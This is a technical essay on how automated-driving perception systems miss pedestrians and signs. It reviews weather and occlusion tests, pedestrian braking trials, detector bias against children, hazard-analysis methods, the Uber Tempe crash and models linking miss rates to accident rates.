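The system may encounter a new object in a familiar scene, such as an unfamiliar animal on an ordinary street. It may also encounter a familiar object in conditions that change the whole image, such as a pedestrian in fog when the developers trained the model only on images from clear days.

More training data solves both problems only by this definition. Once developers add enough foggy images, fog no longer counts as a corner case, but the detector may still do badly in it. Fog is both an unfamiliar condition and a physical limit, and more data helps only with the unfamiliarity. Training can teach a network to make better use of the 7 percent of contrast that remains at 45 metres, but it can't restore the other 93 percent.

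Even there, extra training can fix only part of the problem. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared a general-purpose detector, the small version of YOLOv12, before and after extra training on street scenes with pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.25, hidden ankles raised the miss rate by about 33 percentage points before the training and about 21 points after it, but the miss rate for all pedestrians rose from 20 to 23 percent. Rare cases are also expensive to collect, and nobody can list them all in advance.

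A detector cannot find a child who is completely hidden behind a van, however much data it is trained on. Schmidt and colleagues treat this as a matter of behaviour and say the system can learn to "drive slowly near parked cars, since children can appear". Data can train the planner to expect people in such places, but the detector still has to find the child once part of the child is visible.

### A half-hidden stop sign

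In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how weather and obstruction combine. They ran five detectors on simulated drives toward a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 belong to the widely used YOLO series, while DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR use the transformer design. All five were trained on COCO, the general collection of photographs.

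The first 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. Another 1,056 used harsher weather and more kinds of obstacle. Each scenario tested whether the five detectors' average score for the sign reached 0.75 before the car came within its dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 metres.

Detection failed in many scenarios. Of the weather settings, fog and the height of the sun mattered most, but a parked ambulance that partly hid the sign was enough to cause failure in clear daylight. In that case, the average score was close to zero at the stopping distance and did not pass 0.75 until the car was about 13.5 metres away. With the same ambulance on a rainy night, the score rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car got closer, and reached 0.75 only at about 12.5 metres. The detectors eventually found the sign in each case,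 so a count over all images would include some successes, but these came too late for the car to stop comfortably before the sign.

The team also drove a real car at 25 mph toward a stop sign partly hidden by a person. All five detectors scored the sign near zero until the car was 19 metres away, the distance it needed to stop. They became confident at about 13 metres. Because all five missed the sign at the same time, comparing their outputs would have given no warning.

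These results don't give a failure rate for driving. Vassilev and colleagues describe selected failures in detail and acknowledge that the simulator simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur. An average score of 0.75 is also a demanding standard, since a system could act on a lower score.

The evidence on glare is also weak. A stop sign with altered colours and texture scored about 0.40 at the stopping distance in clear weather with a high sun, and about 0.40 again in the example meant to show the added effect of glare. The simulated sun in that example was ten degrees below the horizon, where a real sun would not cause glare.

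### Braking for pedestrians at night

Track tests of ordinary cars come closer to measuring missed encounters, since each run is one encounter. The cars have a human driver and a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. For AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American Automobile Association drove four models at 25 mph toward an adult dummy crossing the road. At night the cars used low beams, and there were no street lights. The driver released the accelerator after a warning but did not brake. The table shows how many of five runs ended without a collision:

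| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Honda Accord | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The four cars together avoided 90 percent of collisions by day and 60 percent at night. In 2019, earlier versions of the same models hit the dummy in every night run. But these combined figures don't show that the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of the five night runs with high-visibility clothing. Across all four cars, the same clothing seemed to help slightly.

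Five runs per cell is a small sample, and a collision doesn't prove that the detector missed the dummy. In the daytime runs with ordinary clothing, for example, the Tesla warned the driver every time but never braked automatically, and it hit the dummy twice.

Tests of cars other than the Accord support the finding about clothing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, drove three 2023 models at 25 mph toward a dummy in four different outfits (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). When the dummy's limbs had reflective strips, which are meant to help human drivers recognise a moving person, the Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 did not slow down, with or without extra light on the crossing.

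More light did not always help either. With the dummy in white, the CR-V did not slow down on an unlit road. It cut its speed by 95 percent with 10 lux of light, but by only 62 percent with 20 lux.

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run but one. At least one car's sensors can therefore detect a pedestrian with reflective strips in the dark. The test can't show whether the Forester did better because of its sensors or its software, and IIHS could not say why the other two systems struggled.

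Crash records show the same contrast between average and difficult conditions. Earlier research by IIHS found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces the pedestrian crash rate by 27 percent overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads. About 77 percent of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, according to figures AAA cites.

The average a tester reports depends on the mix of test conditions. If 77 percent of AAA's runs in ordinary clothing had been by day, the results would imply that the cars avoid 83 percent of collisions. If 77 percent had been at night, the figure would be 67 percent. Neither mix is certain to be right, because deaths also depend on speed and on how drivers and pedestrians behave, but the daytime mix would make the cars look better than they are.

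### Children and other groups that detectors miss more often

The pedestrian's age matters about as much as the time of day. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on four collections of street images, using only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and little hidden. The average miss rates were:

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 18.8 percent | 41.3 percent |
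| Night | 37.7 percent | 63.2 percent |
| All images | 23.8 percent | 43.9 percent |

The gap in miss rates between children and adults was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, and it was proportionally larger for the better detectors. Faster R-CNN, one of the two best, missed 5 percent of adults but 26 percent of children. An engineer who saw only the figure for adults would think it comfortably better than a detector that finds 90 percent of pedestrians.

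Overall recall barely reflects the gap, because the images contained 591 labelled children and 19,524 adults. A detector that found every adult and no children would have an overall recall of 97 percent.

It is well established that detectors miss children more often than adults. Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, had already found this in all 24 of the best-performing methods. The cause is less clear. Brandao suggested that children are scarce in the training images, that detectors do poorly on small figures, and that children run, play and bend down more than adults. Li and colleagues favour size, because both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes. That comparison doesn't separate size from rarity. Doing so would require comparing children and adults of the same height in the image. The remedy depends on the cause, since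 more images of children would help with rarity and unusual postures, while a small figure may need a sharper camera or a shorter distance.

Findings on skin tone are smaller and less consistent. According to a summary by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) found that precision was 2.8 percent lower for darker-skinned people in low light. Li and colleagues found almost no average difference, with miss rates of 29.7 percent for darker-skinned and 30.2 percent for lighter-skinned pedestrians. Three of the eight detectors they tested missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often.

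*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested one detector on photographs labelled with a finer scale of skin tones. The detector found lighter-skinned people somewhat more reliably. When each tone had the same number of images, recall was still higher for lighter-skinned people, but the detector's confidence was not clearly higher. The results seem to depend on the detector, the images and the sample size, so they don't support a single figure for the effect of skin tone.

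Posture and partial occlusion also affect how often detectors miss people. At a threshold of 0.25, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that a hidden joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head. The miss rate was 7 points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people in a walking pose. For people seen from the side, it was 3 points higher than for people facing the car and 6 points higher than for people facing away. These differences hardly changed when the researchers excluded people who appeared small in the image, so distance does not explain them.

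### Why danger and poor detection often coincide

Many of the things that make detection harder also make an encounter more dangerous. Rain obscures the view and makes the road slippery. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance in metres as

$$\text{stopping distance} = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250\,f}$$

where $s$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction of the road. At 30 mph and with a reaction time of one second, a car needs 26 metres on dry asphalt ($f = 0.75$) and 51 metres on wet asphalt ($f = 0.25$). On a wet road the detector therefore has to find the same object at twice the distance and through the rain.

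A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car is partly hidden at first and leaves the system the least time to react. The parked car typically hides the legs, and hiding the legs impairs detection more than hiding any other part of the body. People crossing the road usually appear side-on, and they are more likely to enter the vehicle's path than people walking along the pavement. People wearing reflective strips are often road workers or emergency crews, whose jobs put them in the road.

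However, people close to the car, who are in more immediate danger, also appear larger and so are easier to detect, as Feifel and colleagues' results for people within stopping distance suggest. Premise 2 can therefore be too pessimistic for a nearby pedestrian in plain view on a dry day, even if it is too optimistic for one who steps out from behind a van in the rain.

### Slowing down or refusing to drive

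Unlike a detector in a laboratory test, a vehicle can make its task easier by slowing down. By the same formula, a car on wet asphalt that slows from 48 to about 32 km/h needs no more room to stop than at 48 km/h on a dry road. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the stopping distance enough that the image of the farthest pedestrian the car must detect in time keeps 27 percent of its contrast instead of 7 percent.

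Designers can also exclude difficult conditions from the operational design domain, as Salvi and colleagues did with rain and fog. Schmidt and colleagues point out that BMW's and Daimler's Level 3 systems operated only in traffic jams, a condition other researchers had classed as an anomaly. A detector's miss rate in fog doesn't apply to a car that never drives in fog. But these restrictions also limit the benefit, because a system that doesn't operate at night can't prevent collisions then.

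How well this works depends on how reliably the system avoids bad conditions. In the no-entry sign example, an aircraft that avoided every bad encounter would miss only about one sign in two million. But to meet the safety objective, it would have to avoid all but about one in 300 of the bad encounters. If it could not avoid them, it would need to cut its miss rate per image in bad conditions from 0.55 to about 0.18.

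A system can most easily avoid a condition that lasts for a while and that it can recognise, such as nightfall or a bank of fog. A rule about weather or time of day would not have helped with the ambulance in front of the stop sign in clear daylight, and it will not help with children who appear between parked cars on a sunny afternoon. A car that drives in cities has to expect such encounters, and it can prepare for them only by going slowly enough to stop for someone it has not yet detected.

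## Hazard analysis when the detector can be wrong

Engineers use *hazard analysis* to find safety requirements before anyone gets hurt. They list the hazards of the whole vehicle and work out what could cause each one. They then write a *derived safety requirement*, such as "drive slowly past parked vans", to make the cause less likely or its effects less severe. In the simplest version that Molloy and McDermid describe, analysts ask what would happen if each function, such as braking, didn't act when it should, acted when it shouldn't, or acted in the wrong way.

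### Looking for broken parts

In the older methods, engineers look for parts that can fail. In a *failure modes and effects analysis*, they take the components one at a time, list the ways each can fail, and trace the effects. In a *fault tree*, they start from the accident and work back to the failures that could produce it. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a pressurised tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts, and fragments injure people nearby. Engineers can put a barrier between any two of these events, and if the failures are random, they can combine the probabilities along the chain.

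This works if components behave the same way in the system as they do alone, and if accidents come from random failures. Leveson and Thomas argue that software breaks these assumptions, and one of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect touchdown but also gave false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected those signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements. Although no part had failed, the software treated the signals as touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

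A learned detector can miss a half-hidden pedestrian even when every part is working, so analysts have no broken part to list or failure rate to look up. They also can't easily define a failure as a departure from the specification because, as Molloy and McDermid point out, developers don't explicitly specify what a learned model should do.

### Guidewords at a pedestrian crossing

A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) suits perception better because analysts look for departures from the intended result, whatever their cause. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes it as structured team brainstorming that dates from the 1960s. It comes from the chemical industry, where a team follows the pipes in a plant's design and applies guidewords such as "more" and "less" to the volume and pressure of each flow.

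Molloy and McDermid treated perception as a flow of information and adapted the guidewords to it. They dropped "before" and "after" because the planner depends on the contents of the world model, not the order in which they arrived. They added "intermittent" because real systems had failed that way.

| Guideword | Meaning for perception |
|---|---|
| No or not | Misses a relevant object |
| More | Reports several objects too many |
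| Less | Misses several objects |
| As well as | Reports an object that is not there |
| Part of | Misses one element of the scene |
| Other than / instead | Gives an object the wrong label |
| Reverse | Gets a sign wrong, such as toward instead of away |
| Early | Reports an object sooner than necessary |
| Late | Reports an object too late for safe behaviour |
| Intermittent | Finds an object in some images only, or keeps changing its label |

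Several of these overlap, and Molloy and McDermid accept that experience might reduce them to misses and false alarms.

The team first describes a scenario, including the type of road, the weather, the people present and what counts as success. It then takes one piece of information the vehicle needs, applies a guideword, and records the deviation, the hazard, the possible causes and a derived requirement. Molloy and McDermid's worked tables cover functions such as lane centring and cruise control. The rows below apply their guidewords to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h on a slippery street when an adult steps out from behind a parked van. The 22 metres is the stopping distance Feifel and colleagues calculated for that speed.

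| Guideword | Deviation | Possible behaviour | Derived requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No or not | The detector never reports the pedestrian | The car keeps its speed | Where a parked vehicle hides the kerb, the planner must slow down enough to stop for someone who steps out |
| Late | The detector reports the pedestrian at 12 metres | The car brakes but can't stop in time | The detector must report a visible pedestrian at least 22 metres away, or the car must drive more slowly |
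| Intermittent | The pedestrian disappears from some images | The car starts to brake, then stops braking | The tracker must keep the pedestrian's position and motion through short gaps and changes of label |
| Other than | The detector labels the pedestrian a post | The planner expects the object to stay where it is | The planner must allow for movement by any upright object near a crossing |
| Reverse | The tracker reports that the pedestrian is walking away | The car keeps its speed | The tracker must check the reported direction against the last few positions |
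| As well as | The detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there | The car brakes hard and the car behind hits it | The system must confirm a new object before it brakes hard |

Only the "late" row puts a requirement on the detector, and even there the car can slow down instead. The other rows put their requirements on the tracker, the planner or the system as a whole, so improving the detector is only one way to make a miss less dangerous.

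The rows can also conflict. Confirming an object before braking hard prevents false alarms, but it takes time and can make an otherwise timely detection late.

Analysts also make mistakes. Molloy and McDermid write in one table that an emergency braking system brakes too early when it overestimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. It would brake too late, as they correctly write in another table. Such slips are easy to make when an analyst has dozens of similar rows to fill in, which is one reason to do the work in a team.

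### Late and intermittent detection in Tempe

Molloy and McDermid illustrate both "late" and "intermittent" with the Uber crash in Tempe. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a stretch of road four lanes wide, away from any crosswalk.

 Molloy and McDermid write that the system identified her as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact. The investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that it never did:

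| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
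| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software ignored Herzberg's earlier positions when it predicted her path. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software treated an object labelled "other" as static, and predicted that a newly labelled bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. Neither rule allowed for someone walking across the road.

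The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. After the delay, the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently. Its design allowed full automatic braking only if that would prevent the collision altogether. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

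The system had detected her early enough to stop. NTSB gives its braking limits as 7 metres per second squared, building up at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from just under 45 mph. It was roughly 108 metres away when the radar first detected Herzberg, about 50 metres away at 2.6 seconds and about 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds. (NTSB reports the speeds and times but not this calculation.)

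A detection rate would have revealed little of this. The system tracked Herzberg until the crash, so its detection rate would be close to 100 percent if labels were ignored and zero if only detections labeled "pedestrian" counted. Piazzoni and colleagues' simulated car failed in a similar way when it detected a pedestrian in every image but repeatedly failed to link those detections.

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a search for broken parts would have found nothing. The NTSB named the distracted operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking.

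After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators it estimated the revised system would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The change implements the requirement in the "intermittent" row above. Analysts could have written that requirement without knowing why the labels kept changing, although it is easier to think of after a crash.

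### Finding unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson developed *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It starts from commands instead of information, on the premise that accidents happen when a controller gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, whether or not anything has broken. Leveson and Thomas divide the analysis into four steps, applied here to the same crossing.

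1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is an injury to a pedestrian. The hazard is that the car doesn't keep a safe distance from people.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The planner commands the brakes, and the sensors and detector send information back. The planner acts on its *process model*, which in this case is the world model.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways. The planner may fail to brake with a pedestrian in its path, brake hard on a clear road with a car close behind, brake too late, or stop braking too soon.
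4. **Identify loss scenarios.** Analysts work out why the planner might do each of these things.

Analysts turn each unsafe action into a constraint, such as "the planner must brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path". The wording has to describe the real situation, so "the planner does not brake when it believes the crossing is empty" would be a mistake. The false belief is a cause and belongs in step 4.

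Missed detections therefore enter the analysis at the last step. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives analysts the sentence "Controller incorrectly believes X because …" to complete. The planner may believe the crossing is empty because a van hides the pedestrian's legs, or because the tracker dropped her after the detector missed her in several images. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, offers a more formal procedure for this step, partly because new practitioners may get stuck. With a learned detector, even an experienced analyst soon reaches "because the score was below the threshold" and can't easily go further, since the reasons for the score lie inside the network.

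STPA is deliberately a worst-case method. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to record an unsafe action even if a backup exists, because the backup might not work. Premise 3 of the original argument, that nothing stands between a miss and harm, is the same worst-case assumption. It is sensible when looking for hazards because it stops analysts from dismissing one too early. But it gives no estimate of how often a backup will fail, so it can't support the claim that one danger in ten ends in harm.

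Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found every cause that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They are promoting their own method, and Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) disagree about the cost. In *UniSTPA*, they rate both STPA and HAZOP as high in cost and time, and fault trees as low. Molloy and McDermid think STPA has merit for the whole vehicle but prefer HAZOP for sensing, where the problem is the information itself. The two methods work well together. An analyst can use STPA to show that a late braking command is dangerous, then use HAZOP to find which perception errors would delay it.

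### From a triggering condition to hazardous behaviour

Analysts can organise these findings with the causal chain that ISO (2022) sets out in ISO 21448, from triggering condition and functional insufficiency to wrong output and hazardous behaviour. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, apply the chain to a stop sign. The other two columns apply it to the pedestrian crossing and to NTSB's findings:

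| Link in the chain | Pedestrian crossing | Stop sign | Tempe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The detector is unreliable when something hides a person's legs | Small, deliberate changes to an image can fool the network | The software drops an object's history when its label changes |
| Triggering condition | A van stands beside the crossing | Someone has put a specially designed patch in the scene | A woman pushes a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk |
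| Wrong output | The object list contains no pedestrian | The object list contains no stop sign | The object stands still or follows the next lane |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car keeps its speed | The car doesn't stop at the intersection | The car drives on toward her |

Separating the links is useful because the same wrong output can have several causes. A network may miss a stop sign because of a patch, or because its training data included no signs of that design. Abrecht and colleagues point out that different triggering conditions may need different remedies. Training on deliberately altered images may help against the patch, but it won't help the network recognize a sign design missing from its training data.

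The chain can also end before it reaches a hazard. In another of their examples, an unfamiliar sign requires drivers to stop. The network mistakes it for a different sign that also requires stopping, so the car stops anyway.

Harm may occur only when more than one insufficiency acts at once. ISO describes a highway assistance system that steers wrongly under one triggering condition and a camera that fails to detect an inattentive driver under another. In this example, harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver.

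Engineers can break the chain in several places. ISO's options include modifying the system, restricting its use, handing control to someone else and dealing with foreseeable misuse. At the crossing, they could add a sensor with a different view or limit the car's speed beside parked vehicles.

### Trials on learned components

Recent trials suggest that analysing faults alone can miss hazards from learned perception. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analysed a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The hazard was that perception might wrongly classify a road as suitable and switch the function on.

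They first rated this hazard under ISO 26262, which uses three scores. Severity ($S$) runs from 0 to 3, exposure ($E$), meaning how often the situation arises, from 1 to 4, and controllability ($C$) from 0 to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control. If neither $S$ nor $C$ is zero, the standard's table amounts to adding the scores:

$$S + E + C = 7,\ 8,\ 9,\ 10 \;\longrightarrow\; \text{level A, B, C, D}$$

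These are *automotive safety integrity levels*, and D carries the strictest requirements. A total of 6 or less is rated "QM", for quality management, which means ordinary quality control is enough. Abbaspour and colleagues gave the hazard a severity of 2 and a controllability of 2 and rated it QM, which is possible under the table only if the exposure is 1 or 2.

They then analysed the same function under ISO 21448 and gave it the same scores for severity and controllability. This time the scores required a closer look at the remaining risk, because the hazard could cause injury and drivers could not always control it. The analysis led them to require several different ways of checking that the car is on a suitable road.

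The example shows that a perception error can create a hazard despite a QM rating, but Abbaspour and colleagues only assumed, for illustration, that the risk was too high.

Broad categories of weakness produce less useful requirements. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies an ISO 26262-style analysis to five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation to new situations, slow computation, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness to altered inputs. It also examines how an attacker could exploit each one, for example with a sticker that makes a network detect an empty road where there is a vehicle.

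For poor generalisation, the hazard was a collision with an object that the system failed to detect in unfamiliar conditions. The resulting safety goal was "reliable detection and classification of objects in diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios". This goal largely restates the problem, and an engineer could not test a car against it. The pedestrian-crossing rows are easier to use because each starts with a specific error in a specific place.

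Kou and colleagues applied STPA to a highway driving function that uses an end-to-end model. Standard STPA treats such a model as a single controller, so analysts can see that it might give a bad steering command but not which part would be responsible. Kou and colleagues split the model into perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. They also extended the analysis to the people and processes that produce the model, from designing training scenes to checking the finished system. An "unsafe control action" could then be a developer's choice of scenes that leaves out important situations and biases the training data.

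They report that an analysis limited to the system in operation would have missed most of these unsafe actions. That is almost true by definition, since many of them occur before the system operates. They also present only some of their results and don't compare them with an independent team's. The extension is still useful because it lets analysts direct requirements at people who can act on them. For example, a manager can require the data team to collect images of children, but can't order a trained network to recognise them.

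*RL-STPA* (2026) deals with controllers that learn by trial and error. It likewise concludes that analysts have to reinterpret the steps of STPA, which map clearly onto engineered components but not onto a trained network.

### Harmless errors, combinations and common causes

Many of the errors these methods find are harmless. Molloy and McDermid show a crossing where a detector misses several pedestrians but finds the one most at risk, and they consider the car's behaviour arguably still safe. They also describe a Tesla that displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck, an error that would probably have disappeared as the car drove on. Another Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, which could be dangerous if the car slowed down and surprised the driver behind it. Analysts can't infer the number of hazards from the number of errors, because they need to know the system and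 the traffic situation to judge which errors are hazardous.

The number of cases also grows quickly. Molloy and McDermid's tables for radar-based cruise control cover four quantities, five guidewords and three types of road, which makes 60 cases for one function with one sensor. If two of the four quantities can be wrong at once, there are another 150 pairs of errors on each type of road. Weather and operating modes, such as pulling away from a standstill, add more cases.

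Molloy and McDermid suggest skipping guidewords that repeat earlier results and sharing analyses of common functions between manufacturers. Aircraft makers already work similarly, starting from lists of known hazards and adding to them when a design is new, as with the steerable landing gear on the Airbus A380.

Common-cause failures are a more serious gap. Molloy and McDermid analyse each type of sensor separately, because sensors fail in different ways, and suggest using one type to make up for another's weaknesses. They warn that connected perception systems may have many failures in common but leave analysing these to future work. A requirement to add lidar may therefore look sufficient in the camera's table even if the same parked van blocks both sensors.

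A hazard analysis also doesn't show how often a detector will miss someone, or in which images. Molloy and McDermid's tables repeatedly list "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a possible cause of errors, which is true but doesn't help anyone predict the next one. Leveson and Thomas likewise leave numbers blank in their example constraints for an aircraft's automatic brakes, such as the requirement that the brakes act within "TBD seconds" of touchdown. For a detector, engineers have to specify how soon it must find a pedestrian and how often it may miss one.

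## How many misses a system can tolerate

An engineer who wants to limit how often a detector may miss someone has to know how often the system meets danger and how often a miss ends in harm. Multiplied by the miss rate, these give the accident rate:

$$\lambda = r \times m \times q$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of accidents per hour, $r$ the number of encounters per hour, $m$ the probability that the system misses an encounter, and $q$ the probability that a miss ends in harm. If the safety objective allows at most $\lambda_{\max}$ accidents per hour, the highest tolerable miss rate is

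$$m_{\max} = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{r \times q}$$

Premise 3, that nothing prevents a miss from causing harm, amounts to setting $q$ to 1. The original argument gives no value for $r$, although the accident rate depends on it just as much. Even if every miss caused harm, a system that missed one encounter in ten would average only one accident per 100,000 hours if it had one encounter per 10,000 hours.

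Both values depend on what counts as an encounter. If it means every occasion when a car gets close to the one ahead, encounters are common and a miss rarely does harm. If it means only occasions when the car will crash unless it brakes immediately, encounters are rare and most misses do harm. Either definition works as long as it is used for both $r$ and $q$.

### Road hazards on a German motorway

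Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, estimated $r$ from drone recordings of German motorways. The team, from City, University of London and Intel, looked at cars travelling at 100 to 130 km/h. They counted a hazard whenever a car would have hit the one in front within 5 seconds if the front car braked gently and the rear car sped up. By this definition, human drivers ran into a new hazard after about 18 seconds of ordinary driving, a rate of 197 an hour. (Each hazard lasted about 4 seconds, so the true count is nearer 160 an hour. The difference is too small to matter here.)

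In their model, the automated car either recognises a hazard at once or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard usually gets noticed a second or more later, and the late reaction ends in an accident with a probability of 1 or 2 in 10,000. Popov and colleagues then calculated the chance of at least one accident in 9,100 hours, which is a little over a year of non-stop driving and more than a million kilometres:

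| Share of hazards overlooked | Chance of an accident in 9,100 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Almost 2 percent |
| 5 in 10,000 | 8 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 30 percent |

The simple formula reproduces the first two results. In 9,100 hours the car meets about 1.8 million hazards. If it overlooks 1 in 10,000, it reacts late 180 times, and if 1 late reaction in 10,000 ends in an accident, the chance of an accident is 1.8 percent. For the last row, the same calculation gives 16 percent, which doesn't match the published figure. That figure seems to be based on 2 accidents per 10,000 late reactions.

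Popov and colleagues take one severe accident in 100,000 hours as the level of a human driver and so as the target. They don't work out what a 90 percent detector would do, but the formula shows it:

$$197 \times 0.1 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.002 \text{ accidents per hour}$$

That is about one accident every 500 hours, roughly 200 times the target rate. To meet the target, the car could overlook at most about 5 hazards in 10,000. On these assumptions, the original argument reaches the right conclusion, but its reasoning is wrong because only one miss in 10,000 causes harm. The car fails to meet the target because it encounters so many hazards.

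The paper holds its results to a stricter standard than its own target of one accident in 100,000 hours. It describes safety as "modest" even when the car overlooks only 1 hazard in 10,000, because human drivers cover hundreds of millions of kilometres per death. At that miss rate, the modelled car would have an accident about every 58 million kilometres, which is five times better than the target. This is worse than the human record for deaths but better than the record for injuries, which Popov and colleagues put at several million kilometres per injury.

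Detection is only part of the problem. Popov and colleagues also let the car respond wrongly to hazards that it had recognised in time. A wrong response to just one in a million of them raised the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours to more than 80 percent. The formula needs a second term to cover this:

$$\lambda = r\,[\,m\,q + (1-m)\,q'\,]$$

where $q'$ is the probability of an accident after a timely detection. With 197 hazards an hour, a perfect detector would still miss the target unless $q'$ were below about 1 in 20 million.

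### If every miss were fatal

*Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of conference slides (Lala, 2021), gives a much stricter estimate. Lala starts from the US rate of 5.5 road deaths per 10 million hours of driving and assumes that a driver makes 10 safety-critical decisions an hour in good conditions and 100 in hard ones, such as city traffic at night or in snow. If every miss kills someone, a machine can match human drivers only if it misses at most 5.5 critical objects in 100 million in good conditions and 5.5 in a billion in hard ones. Lala describes a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 as excellent for machine learning.

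The limit for hard conditions is about 90,000 times stricter than the 5 in 10,000 that follows from the motorway model. Most of that gap comes from $q$, which Lala sets at 1 instead of 1 in 10,000. Counting only deaths instead of all severe accidents makes the objective another 18 times stricter, but Lala's lower number of encounters loosens the limit by a factor of two.

$q$ can't be 1 for decisions this frequent. By Lala's figures, a car that detected nothing in hard conditions would then kill someone every 36 seconds. Crash statistics also suggest that $q$ is below 1. Two reports come from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA, the US road safety agency, pool their data. According to *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), US police reported an estimated 6.2 million crashes in 2024, and *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes*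 (2025) gives 40,901 road deaths for 2023. That is roughly one death for every 150 reported crashes, and drivers overlook many things without crashing.

Lala points out two ways the estimate may be too lenient. Perception causes only some of the deaths for which human drivers are responsible, so a machine's share of the allowance should be smaller. In very difficult driving, critical decisions probably come every few seconds. But even a tenfold correction for each would matter far less than the choice of $q$.

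### The 2025 model

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) extends the same team's earlier model to roads with junctions, where cars drove at up to 80 km/h. The extended model separates driving between junctions from driving through them, and speeds above 54 km/h from lower ones. Accidents at the higher speeds count as serious and the rest as minor. A hazard is now any occasion when a car has to brake at 2 metres per second squared or more.

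In one experiment, the car overlooked 1 hazard in 1,000 and otherwise made no mistakes. After 9,100 hours, the chance was 0.1 percent for a serious accident and 0.12 percent for a minor one. In 2022, the same miss rate had led to an accident more than 30 percent of the time, over a hundred times as often.

Hazards had not become rarer, since the recordings show cars switching from fast driving between junctions to braking several hundred times per hour of such driving. The most likely explanation is a change of unit. The 2022 model gives each late detection a fixed chance of ending in an accident, while the 2025 model appears to use a rate per hour spent in danger. A late-detected hazard lasts a few seconds, or about a thousandth of an hour, so the same 1 in 10,000 would mean about a thousand times less risk. Another experiment supports this reading. When the car's response to detected hazards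 failed at a "rate" of 1 in 100,000, the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours was about 3 percent. If 1 in 100,000 had been the chance of failure per hazard, and hazards had been as frequent as on the motorway, the car would have had about 18 accidents.

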